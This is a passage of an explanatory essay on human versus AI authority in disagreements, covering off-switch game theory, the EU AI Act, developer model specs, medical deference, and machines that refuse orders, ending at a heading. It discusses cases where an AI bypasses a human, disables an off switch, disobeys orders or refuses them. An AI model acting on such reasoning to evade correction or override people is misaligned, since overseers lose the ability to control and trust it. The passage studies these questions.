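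That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because somebody can be accountable for a system without deciding each case. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and held the airline responsible. Money can settle a dispute over a fare, but a defendant jailed before trial needs someone who can explain why he is being detained, hear his answer and change the decision, and a company that is accountable only for its software's average performance can't give him that.

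Holding people accountable is also unfair unless they have real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A radiologist with ten seconds for each alert is in roughly that position. The accountability argument therefore supports giving people the time, information and power to refuse, rather than only requiring their signature.

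People also know things that nobody entered into the system. A judge may have heard that the defendant's sister will drive him to court, while a risk score built only from his age and criminal record can't reflect that. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, note that even a robot that knew exactly what a person wanted but lacked one key fact could choose a course the person knows to be disastrous. When the AI has the fact and the person lacks it, the same argument favors the AI's judgment.

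Finally, a person can notice that a system keeps going wrong in the same way. A program has the same weakness at every hospital that installs it, whereas doctors differ in the mistakes they make. A radiologist who works out why the Johns Hopkins software circled biopsy clips can discount the next such circle without waiting for a new version. But the radiologist first has to find out which circles were wrong, and hospitals don't always collect that information.

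### The off-switch game

These are reasons for people to keep control. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead asked when an AI built to serve a person would do better by leaving the decision to that person.

Their game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how good its planned action would be for her. It moves first and has three options. It can act immediately without asking her, switch itself off, or tell her the plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0. The action is worth some amount U, which the human knows and the robot does not.

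Suppose a digital assistant is about to book a non-refundable flight for its owner. Given its information about her, the booking is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| The assistant's choice | If the booking is good (0.6) | If the booking is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a person who always judges correctly | +10 | 0 | 6 |
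| Ask a person who is right with probability q | 10q | −10(1 − q) | 10q − 4 |

Asking a perfect judge is worth 6, because she lets the good booking through and stops the bad one. That is 4 more than acting at once, because she prevents a loss of 10 points four times in ten. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in general that if the human judges correctly, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in the theorem that free information never has negative expected value, since the robot learns from her answer whether U is above or below zero.

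The gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. At 99% confidence that the booking is good, acting at once is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9. A completely certain robot gains nothing by asking, and it loses if she might answer wrongly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore warn designers that an overconfident AI will be hard to correct. Programming it to doubt everything doesn't solve the problem, because an AI with too little confidence is of little use. In their simulations, this loss of usefulness was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

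The game's result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the robot already aims at what is good for the human. The result offers no reassurance about an AI that pursues some other goal, because her switch would only be an obstacle to that goal. The second is that her decision is the robot's only way to learn more about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

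### When the person can be wrong

Real people misjudge. A person who is right with probability q lets a good booking through with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so asking is worth

0.6 × 10q − 0.4 × 10(1 − q) = 10q − 4.

This beats acting at once, which is worth 2, only when q exceeds 0.6, which is also the assistant's chance of being right if it goes ahead. The two match in general. If the booking is good with some other probability p, above one half, then acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1) and asking is worth 10(p + q − 1), so asking is worth 10(q − p) more. With equal stakes on both sides, asking is better exactly when the person is right more often than the assistant would be, so an assistant that is right 95% of the time should ask only someone who is right more often than that.

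The original game therefore favours human authority only because it assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. That assumption is plausible when the question is what she wants, since the assistant's owner is the best authority on whether she would like to be in Lisbon in March. It is much less plausible when the question is whether a patch on a mammogram is cancer. When the human and the AI disagree about facts, the game supports human authority only as far as the person's track record justifies it.

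Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not be able to switch an AI off. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the child cannot judge its driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. Most supervisors have better judgment than a toddler but still make mistakes, and the paper models them as making most of those mistakes when little is at stake.

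Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop this model of human error and allow any error rates, including different rates for good and bad actions. This makes a large difference when the stakes are unequal. If the probabilities stay as they were in the example but a bad action loses 50 points instead of 10, acting at once is worth −14, so the choice is between asking and doing nothing.

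| Supervisor | Good actions approved | Bad actions stopped | Correct decisions overall | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 95% | 50% | 77% | −4.3 |
| Cautious | 50% | 95% | 68% | +2.0 |

The permissive supervisor is right more often than the cautious one, but asking the permissive supervisor is worse than doing nothing. The cautious supervisor is still worth asking, despite blocking half of all good actions. So the overall share of correct decisions is a poor guide to who should hold a veto. An organisation needs to know how often its supervisors stop the most damaging actions.

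Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that Wängberg and colleagues model a fallible human as someone who sometimes minimises her own utility, and that the robot in that model never learns her preferences. In Benavoli and colleagues' version, she first tells the robot some of her preferences. In their running example, she compares pairs of risotto recipes with different amounts of butter, and the robot estimates her taste from these comparisons. It then chooses whether to cook a new recipe, stay with the best one she knows or ask her. Her mistakes are mostly slips between recipes she likes almost equally.

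With a person like this, asking is never the best choice for a robot that is certain about her taste. If the robot is uncertain, whether it should ask also depends on how error-prone she is and how far apart the two recipes seem to be. Benavoli and colleagues simulated 1,000 such problems with 30 comparisons each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her taste, as an ordinary neural network would, never asked. Calibration therefore matters in practice, since an AI that can't tell when it is likely to be wrong has no basis for deciding when to consult anyone.

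Benavoli and colleagues also add a penalty for communication. A robot that has no uncertainty then never asks even a perfect judge, and an uncertain robot asks only if the value of the answer exceeds the penalty. In the flight example, asking a perfect judge is no longer worthwhile once the penalty exceeds 4 points. They conclude that people who value the off switch should not penalise the AI for sending them messages. That advice is hard to follow when an AI asks for permission many times a day.

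### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, gives people authority over "high-risk" AI systems regardless of whether the person or the system makes fewer errors. High-risk systems include those that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely.

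Under these provisions, a supervisor can reverse the output for one applicant or borrower, or stop the system before it processes anyone else. Article 14 does not specify when to do either, so a firm's staff may have every power on the list and still approve whatever the system outputs.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd with a camera. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. If each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, and their errors are independent, the pair will confirm only 1% of false matches but reject 19% of true ones. The rule therefore trades more missed matches for fewer false accusations, as the cautious supervisor does in the example above. The benefit may be smaller in practice,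 because two people who look at the same blurred photograph may well make the same mistake. The rule also doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Police forces are obvious users of this technology, so the exception could cover a good part of its use.

As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. The Act's high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 (Pinsent Masons), but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which include remote biometric identification. It will apply to high-risk systems embedded in products from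 2 August 2028 (Pinsent Masons).

### What developers tell their models to do

Article 14 sets rules for the people and companies around a system. The developers of language models also write rules for the models themselves, including what a model should do when a person seems to be making a mistake. An AI can respond in three ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose a radiologist decides not to recall a woman, and an AI agent that handles the clinic's letters has records showing that the patch in her breast has grown.

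- It can voice an objection, by telling the radiologist about the growth and asking whether to go ahead.
- It can decline to take part, by saying openly that it will not write the all-clear letter. The radiologist can still write it.
- It can act against the decision, by booking the recall anyway. Holding the letter back without telling anyone, or writing it badly on purpose, belongs here too, even though it may look like declining.

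Only the first two leave the decision with the radiologist. Declining can still put pressure on the radiologist if nobody else can do the work, or if the AI makes its help conditional on getting its way.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI wants models to use good judgment where their instructions run out while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The passage most relevant to disagreement, quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that a model which follows instructions only literally fails people in cases they did not foresee, but that a model which "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. If a user is about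 to send an angry email, the model can point out that the user may regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually choose as a choice the user has already made.

The Spec has a new section on oversight, which according to Mowshowitz requires models to support correction and shutdown, make their actions easy to follow, and flag any disagreement with a decision. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an example from the new text that closely resembles the off-switch game. An agent pays a user's bills automatically but asks first when a payee's bank details have changed. The change makes a bad outcome more likely and the payment may be hard to reverse, so asking becomes more valuable.

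OpenAI intends its models to follow a user's instructions even when they disagree, unless something with higher authority forbids it. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, dated October 2025, puts fixed "root" rules first, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, those of developers, those of users, and finally guidelines that context alone can override. When two root rules conflict, the model defaults to inaction. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy essentially unchanged in the new version. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a very large number of people.

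Anthropic gives its model Claude more room to refuse. Its January 2026 constitution for Claude does not require the model to defer to anyone, including Anthropic, about what is true or good. Claude may raise concerns, propose alternatives, ask for further authorisation or, as a conscientious objector would, decline to help with something it judges sufficiently unethical. Anthropic rules out deception, sabotage, deliberately poor work and resistance to shutdown or retraining. It also wants Claude to refuse in order to stay out of a task, not to steer the outcome. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI relies on rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

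Both companies allow a model to tell a person that they are wrong but prohibit it from secretly working around them. Anthropic applies this prohibition even when Claude is confident that it is right and people would agree if they had the same evidence. It wants Claude to be an AI that people can trust even though they don't have that evidence.

These documents describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges, as Cornelißen reports, that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case because much of the harm from a bad decision falls on the user. It is harder to say how firmly a model should object, or when it should refuse, if a doctor's factual mistake will harm a patient outside the conversation.

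### Authority that people use badly

The main objection to human authority is that the formal power to decide is worth little if people use it badly. In the original off-switch example, a person who approves everything lets through every booking, good or bad, so asking is worth 2, the same as acting at once. The organisation pays for a supervisor and gets no better decisions, only a person to blame when one goes wrong. If the person decides by tossing a coin, the value falls to 1. Field data on overrides would have to show how often real supervisors behave in either way, but the worry is serious. Ben Green, who reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, argued in 2022 that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. Worse, in Green's view, the requirement makes faulty algorithms look acceptable.

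Defenders of human authority can reply that the calculation covers only one decision at a time. Each override records that somebody disagreed with the system, and enough of these records can reveal a fault that no single case would. Human oversight also gives the person affected someone to complain to. A supervisor who makes slightly worse decisions than the software on average could still be worth having if a complaint or override helped the hospital find a serious software error before it spread.

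This reply is sound only where somebody checks the overrides against what later turned out to be true. That is hard to do for the cancer alerts that radiologists rejected in the German screening programme. Without that check, nobody can tell from the overrides whether to fix the system or retrain the people.

Another argument for human authority doesn't depend on people being good at individual decisions. Anthropic argues in its constitution that nobody can yet verify an AI's motives and reasoning well enough to know when its judgment deserves trust. The power to correct or stop an AI therefore protects against faults its developers missed. As AI systems overtake specialists, this argument weakens less than the argument from accuracy, because a high score on past cases does not establish what a system will do in untested situations.

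However, this kind of insurance does not require a person to decide every case. A hospital that can change the software's cut-off, audit a sample of its results and withdraw it can still correct it, even if the software decides some scans alone. But for those scans, patients lose access to a person who looked at their case and can explain or change the result.

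## The view that the better-informed party should decide

If accuracy were all that mattered, each decision would go to whichever party was more likely to be right about the case, and a growing number would go to the AI. Professionals already defer to one another this way, as when a family doctor who is unsure about a brain scan accepts the radiologist's reading. It is less clear whether a doctor should treat software like a specialist, or how anyone can tell which party knows more about a particular patient.

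### The doctor's obligation to defer

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor should defer to a superior AI for the same reasons a doctor should defer to a specialist, who knows more about the field, makes fewer errors and predicts better. If an AI system outperforms the specialist in all three ways, even the specialist has an "epistemic obligation" to follow it. Bjerring and Busch accept that other considerations could override this obligation, such as practical know-how that programmers can't encode or a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted care.

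The argument depends on the AI already being more accurate, more reliable and more knowledgeable than the doctor. If it is, the conclusion follows fairly easily. But it is hard to know whether this is true for a particular patient, since software could be more accurate than radiologists across all women and still be less accurate for women with an old surgical scar.

*When the Algorithm Speaks First* makes the more radical objection that a performance figure describes how well software separates cases across a test population and supports no conclusion about an individual. That seems too strong, because doctors rely on similar figures whenever they order a blood test. If software has been right about 95% of women like this one, and nobody knows anything else that sets her apart, 95% is a sensible level of confidence in its answer. The objection does show that the figure has to come from women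 like her.

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens defended a weaker version of this view in 2020. In their example, which Pozzi and colleagues discuss, a dermatologist and an algorithm reach different diagnoses of a skin condition with similar confidence. Grote and Berens write that deferring to the algorithm "would seem like a reasonable choice" because it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. They find this argument most plausible when the doctor is a novice, and they worry that the doctor has no good way to check the algorithm's expertise. They also point out that a doctor has a selfish reason to defer, since following the algorithm is easier to defend if the diagnosis is wrong.

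Learning from several experts doesn't correct mistakes they all make or supply facts that only the doctor knows. In Pozzi and colleagues' example of the patient with a clot in the lung, the system recommends full-dose blood thinners because similar patients did best on them, but the patient has told the doctor about bad experiences with these drugs. The doctor therefore knows more about this patient, although the system may have more information about patients of this type.

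### Patients who want reasons

A doctor who defers to an AI may be unable to explain its conclusions to the patient. Bjerring and Busch imagine a network that has learned from the records of millions of people and estimates that a patient, Mary, has a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. When she asks why her risk is so high, the doctor can say that the network is usually right, but not which facts about her produced the figure or how they fit together. In a second version, the network ranks the removal of both breasts far above the hormone treatment that Mary would prefer. The doctor can discuss side effects with her but can't explain the ranking.

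Bjerring and Busch conclude that a doctor who meets the obligation to defer will break with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together. They describe this conflict but don't try to resolve it. Pozzi and colleagues raise a related worry that doctors who can't reconstruct the reasons for a treatment can't properly answer for it.

One reply is that medicine has always been opaque. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, and few could explain the chemistry of a blood test. Bjerring and Busch answer that somebody can usually explain the blood test, and that even when doctors don't know how a drug works, they can tell patients who took part in its trials and how large the effect was. A network may instead rely on a mix of hundreds of variables, perhaps including hair colour, coffee consumption and holidays in Italy.

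This contrast between drugs and software is exaggerated. A hospital can also tell Mary who took part in a validation study of the network and how often its 92% estimates came true. It can't tell her why she scored so high, but a drug trial doesn't show why the drug should work for her either. The missing reasons seem to matter more in the treatment example, where Mary needs to know whether the ranking depends on a trade-off she would make differently, such as a few extra months of life against the loss of her breasts. A doctor could defer to the network on the probabilities and still leave the choice of treatment to her.

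### When a doctor makes a better system worse

In August 2026 an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* went further and questioned whether a doctor should check the AI at all. According to Medical Economics, the essay argues that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also beats the two together, so a doctor correcting the AI's errors will probably introduce more. The essay predicts this for cognitive tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests, and says AI could be ready to do such work in at least some settings by 2030 (Advisory Board, 2026). John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

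Whether a less accurate doctor can improve on a more accurate AI depends on how much their errors overlap and how well the doctor picks which of the AI's answers to override. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the AI is right about 90 of 100 patients and the doctor is right about 80. The doctor could be wrong about all 10 of the patients the AI gets wrong, or about none of them.

| Patients out of 100 | Errors mostly shared | Errors independent |
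|---|---|---|
| Both right | 78 | 72 |
| Only the AI right | 12 | 18 |
| Only the doctor right | 2 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 2 |

Suppose the doctor sees the AI's answer and, when they disagree, overrides the AI half the time when it is wrong and a sixth of the time when it is right. If their errors are independent, the doctor fixes 4 cases and spoils 3, and the pair gets 91 right. If their errors are mostly shared, the doctor fixes 1 and spoils 2, and the pair gets 89 right. So even when the doctor's judgment stays the same, whether the overrides help depends on how much the errors overlap.

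So the essay's claim doesn't always hold. It will hold where the AI is much more accurate than the doctors, where both make many of the same errors, or where doctors override the AI carelessly. A hospital can estimate all three from its own records if it has kept both parties' independent answers and found out who was right.

### Obedience and the autonomy advantage

The AI in Bjerring and Busch's argument knows more than the doctor. A machine can also have reason to depart from an order when it knows less than the person who gave it, as Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show in *Should Robots be Obedient?*

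In their model, a person knows what she wants and a robot does not. Both want her to get it. In each round she orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. She sometimes gives an order that is not the best one for her, and the robot gradually learns her preferences from all the orders she has given. Milli and colleagues define two quantities:

- **Obedience** is the probability that the robot follows the order.
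- **Autonomy advantage** is the expected extra benefit to the person from the robot's action, compared with following her order: Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(order)], where R is what an action is worth to her.

A robot that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of exactly zero, because it can do better than the person's orders only by sometimes disobeying them.

For example, a commuter might tell her car each morning which of two roads to use. On eight mornings out of ten she names the road that suits her better. On the other two she is half asleep and names the other, which leaves her worse off by the equivalent of ten minutes. The car has estimated from hundreds of her past choices how she trades time against tolls. If it corrects both slips and otherwise obeys, its obedience is 80% and its autonomy advantage averages two minutes a morning. It does better only because it applies her preferences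 more consistently than she does, since it has no information about them that she lacks.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model that acts on its best estimate of a person's preferences does at least as well on average as one that always obeys her, and better unless she always orders the best action. As the robot learns her preferences, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. If she makes more mistakes, the robot's eventual advantage over an obedient one is larger, but it takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are noisier evidence.

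The proof depends on the model being correct. Suppose the commuter also dreads a certain junction, and on three of her eight good mornings she takes the slower road to avoid it. The car's model includes only time and tolls, so the car treats these detours as slips and takes her through the junction. If each of those trips is as bad for her as losing ten minutes, then over ten mornings the car saves her 20 minutes by correcting real slips but leaves her the equivalent of 30 minutes worse off by overriding sensible choices. Its autonomy advantage is now minus one minute a morning, and she would be better off with a car that simply obeyed. Worse, the car would record all five changes of route as successful corrections.

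Milli and colleagues' simulated robots behaved in much the same way. Robots that lacked features the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than obedient robots. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than obedient ones. A designer who isn't sure whether something matters to people should therefore include it as a feature.

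Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how many of them could have been the best choice under any preferences its model allows. If too many fail this check, the model is probably missing something and the robot should go on obeying. Robots with this test did better than robots without it when features were missing, and no worse otherwise. In the commuter's example, the test would reveal the missing feature only if some of her detours were both slower and more expensive than the alternative. Otherwise, the car could attribute each detour, taken individually, to a dislike of tolls.

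Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### When each party knows something different

In that model, the only thing the robot doesn't know is what the person wants. When people and AI disagree about facts, each has often seen something the other has not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to this situation. The AI can still act, switch itself off or wait for the person's permission, but each party sees only some of the facts.

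Their main example is about deleting files. A person's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. An AI assistant has a piece of code that will delete the files. It is either legacy code, which works on version 1.0, or modern code, which works on version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these values for both of them, and not running it is worth 0:

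| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. If she has version 1.0, running unknown code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. If she has version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so she agrees. The expected value of this arrangement is

(0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

Now suppose the AI runs legacy code without asking, because the worst it can do is fail harmlessly, and asks only about modern code. She again refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The expected value rises to

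(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4.

Garber and colleagues show that no other arrangement does as well, although half the time the AI acts without permission from a perfectly rational person whose goals it shares. In the original game, an AI with the right goals never had a reason to bypass such a person. It has one here only because she can't see what kind of code it has.

If either of them could tell the other everything, they would run the code only in the two combinations where it works, and the value would be (3 + 0 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 2. It wouldn't matter which of them then decided. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that a party who has all the other's information can safely be given the decision, even if neither knows all the facts. If a radiologist has earlier scans that the software lacks, and the software detects detail in today's image that the radiologist can't see, neither has all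 the other's information. Giving the software the earlier scans might meet that condition, but the proof also assumes that both parties reason perfectly from what they know.

Garber and colleagues show that it can be best for an AI to ask less often as the person learns more, though one might expect the opposite. Their second example has three equally likely versions of the operating system and two types of code, A and B.

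| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the AI should always ask. She refuses both kinds of version 1 and agrees to version 2.0, which gives an expected value of 1. If she can see the whole number, she agrees to 1.1 and refuses 1.0. Those decisions are right for type B code but wrong for type A, where she would block a gain of 1 and allow a loss of 2. The AI should therefore run type A code without asking and ask only about type B, which raises the expected value to 4/3. The extra information improves her decisions overall but makes them worse for type A code, which she can't recognise.

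These games leave out much of what makes real cases difficult. In them, asking has no downside, the AI and the person want the same thing, and both know the rules and the probabilities. In practice, a person also can't tell an AI that bypasses her because it knows the code is harmless from one that bypasses her for a worse reason. Garber and colleagues therefore warn that designers face a trade-off between better results and an AI that reliably defers. For most disagreements, the practical lesson is to exchange information first and argue about authority only if the disagreement remains.

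### Hand-over rules

A hospital can't hold a long exchange over every scan. A hand-over rule decides in advance which cases the AI settles and which go to a person. In its simplest form, it sends a case x to a person when

P(person is right about x) − P(AI is right about x) > c,

where c is the cost of the person's time, expressed in the same units as accuracy. Where some errors do more harm than others, the rule compares expected harm instead.

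Suppose a clinic decides that a radiologist's reading is worth paying for if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 2 percentage points.

| Scan | AI's chance of being right | Radiologist's chance | Gain | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99% | 97% | −2 | AI |
| Old scar | 70% | 92% | +22 | Radiologist |
| Blurred | 60% | 61% | +1 | AI, or a new scan |

Who decides a case should depend on how much better one party can judge it than the other. A rule that sent every uncertain case to a person would hand over a blurred scan even when the radiologist could hardly help.

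Researchers in medical AI have proposed rules of this sort. The Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar suggested that AI should read the cases it is confident about and that clinicians should read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they are unsure (*Third annual transplant AI symposium*). He also supports a similar model, described in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, in which some scans go entirely to AI, some to a radiologist and some to both. A rule based on confidence needs a well-calibrated AI, since a system that is confident when it is wrong will keep cases it should hand over.

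A person can also review just part of a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, studied this with 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference. They divided the review of each paper into ten aspects, such as originality, clarity and the rigour of its evidence. A language model scored all ten, and a rule then chose a few for a human to judge. They fixed the number of aspects the human would judge and looked for the most useful ones, rather than weighing each aspect against the cost of asking about it.

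The size of the likely disagreement between a human and an AI is a poor guide to which aspects to ask the human about. Suppose an AI scores the originality of three papers as 4, 6 and 8, and a human would score them as 2, 4 and 6. They disagree by two points every time, but anyone who knows this can subtract two from the AI's scores, so asking the human adds nothing. Now suppose the AI gives all three papers 5 for rigour and a human would give 4, 5 and 6. The average disagreement is much smaller, but only the human can say which paper is the most rigorous, because the AI scored them all the same.

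Even this missing information is worth having only if it bears on the final decision. For a single aspect j, Tan and colleagues' formula comes to roughly

value of asking = β_j² × Var(H_j given the AI's scores).

The second term is the variation in the human's score that the AI's scores don't predict, and β_j measures how strongly that variation is related to the outcome. A large but predictable disagreement doesn't make either term large.

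Tan and colleagues used the chosen judgments to predict each paper's average review score, on a scale from 1 to 10. With three aspects chosen in this way, the average error was at most 0.013 points larger than with all ten human judgments. When only two aspects could be chosen, picking those with the largest predicted disagreement raised the average error by 0.08 to 0.14 points, which is large given that the gap between using one model's scores alone and using all ten human judgments was only about 0.2 points.

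The formula chose the same three aspects for every paper: evidence, originality and significance. For this conference, a fixed list of those three did equally well. Tan and colleagues used a language model to extract the human judgments from old reviews instead of having reviewers answer questions. They measured success by how closely the predictions matched the reviewers' average score, so the results give little evidence of whether the papers deserved those scores.

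The rule also never chose ethics, because its formula rewards variation and fewer than 4% of the reviews mentioned ethics. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations list some questions that people must answer regardless of the formula's result, and give a random sample of cases a full human review. The sample is especially important when an AI settles whole cases alone, because there is then no human judgment to compare with the AI's, and its errors can go unnoticed for a long time.

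### Überlingen and the value of a fixed rule

Sometimes nobody has time to work out who knows more. Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. According to the 2004 report by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation, an air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) on their own aircraft issued an instruction to climb. The cargo plane's system issued an instruction to descend, which its crew followed. The Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what either system had issued. Both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

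The two planes' TCAS systems had better information than the controller at that moment. They were exchanging signals directly and had coordinated their advice so that one plane would climb while the other descended. But the Russian crew had no clear rule requiring them to follow TCAS over the controller. The investigators found that the international and company rules were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the crew's own manual treated the controller's instructions as the more important safeguard.

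In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization clarified that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction to climb or descend even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the TCAS instruction.

This rule makes sense even if TCAS is sometimes wrong, because each crew's safest move depends on what the other crew does. If both had followed TCAS, one plane would have climbed and the other descended. A crew that weighs the two instructions, however intelligently, becomes unpredictable to the other crew. A fixed rule can therefore be safer than case-by-case judgment when several people have to act together within seconds. A radiologist who disagrees with software about a mammogram doesn't have to coordinate a split-second response with anyone, so Überlingen is a weak argument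 for automatic deference in medicine.

### Baseball's challenge system

Major League Baseball introduced a different fixed rule in the 2026 season. A human umpire still calls each pitch a ball or a strike, depending on whether it passed through the strike zone. This is an area over home plate whose height depends on the batter's height. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call, and a camera system that tracks the ball then makes the final decision. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

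In the league's main trial, during spring training in 2025, players won 617 of 1,182 challenges, or 52%. They challenged only a small share of calls and picked ones that looked wrong to them, so 52% is not the umpires' overall error rate. Catchers did better than pitchers, perhaps because they have a better view of where the ball crosses the plate.

The machine is better informed on nearly every pitch, yet it decides only the few that a player disputes. The limit on challenges works like the cost c in a hand-over rule. If a player thinks the call is wrong with probability p, a challenge is worth making when

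p × (value of changing the call) > (1 − p) × (value of keeping the challenge for later).

A player who is 40% sure a call is wrong should challenge it only if the call matters at least 1.5 times as much as the challenge they might lose. So players have a reason to save challenges for important pitches, and unimportant mistakes usually stand.

Hospitals could copy the idea by letting staff call on a more accurate system for a limited number of disputed cases. But in baseball, the league has defined the strike zone so precisely that a measurement can settle the dispute, and the people who challenge have seen the pitch. Hospital patients rarely know enough to challenge a reading, and a second program that disagrees with the radiologist doesn't settle whether the patch is cancer.

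### Machines that refuse an order

Besides rules for whose judgment counts, a machine that carries out orders needs a rule for what to do when it judges an order to be a mistake. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that always obeys can be unsafe. Their first example is a robot guide dog whose blind owner says "go" at a green light. The robot has seen a driver running the red light and should not move.

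Slavkovik and colleagues hold that a machine that responsibly refuses an order must give its reasons, and that the user should be able to override some refusals, depending on the grounds. The machine checks in turn whether the order is feasible, safe, legally and ethically acceptable, and efficient.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It endangers the user | Yes |
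| It endangers the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It endangers the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

To override a refusal, users must show that they have the authority and accept liability for the result. If the machine refused on ethical or legal grounds, they must also argue the point with it. A passenger on the way to hospital could use this process to make a robot taxi take an illegal U-turn. A user can't accept a risk on behalf of bystanders, because bystanders can't consent to it.

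This is a position paper, and it leaves the design of such a machine to future work. Some of its answers also conflict. Slavkovik and colleagues write that the guide dog's owner should have no choice, because obeying would cause serious harm, but under their table, users can override a refusal that protects only themselves. In another of their examples, an assistant refuses on moral grounds to send phishing emails. Under the table, a user who accepted liability and got through the argument could make it send them, even though the victims have not consented.

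The proposal is also least helpful when the disagreement is about facts. The robot must use its own view of the situation to decide which row of the table applies before it knows whether the person may overrule it. If the owner thinks from the sound that the car has stopped, but the robot's camera shows it still moving, they disagree about whether there is any danger. Letting the owner override the robot is sensible if her hearing is the better evidence, but otherwise it could kill her.

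## The view that a third judge should settle it

When a doctor and an AI disagree and nobody can tell which of them knows more about the patient, the hospital can ask somebody else. In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (2021), the ethicists Kempt and Nagel propose a "rule of disagreement" for this situation. The doctor makes a diagnosis and then consults the AI. If the two diagnoses match, the doctor goes ahead. If they conflict, a second doctor has to give an opinion.

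### The rule of disagreement

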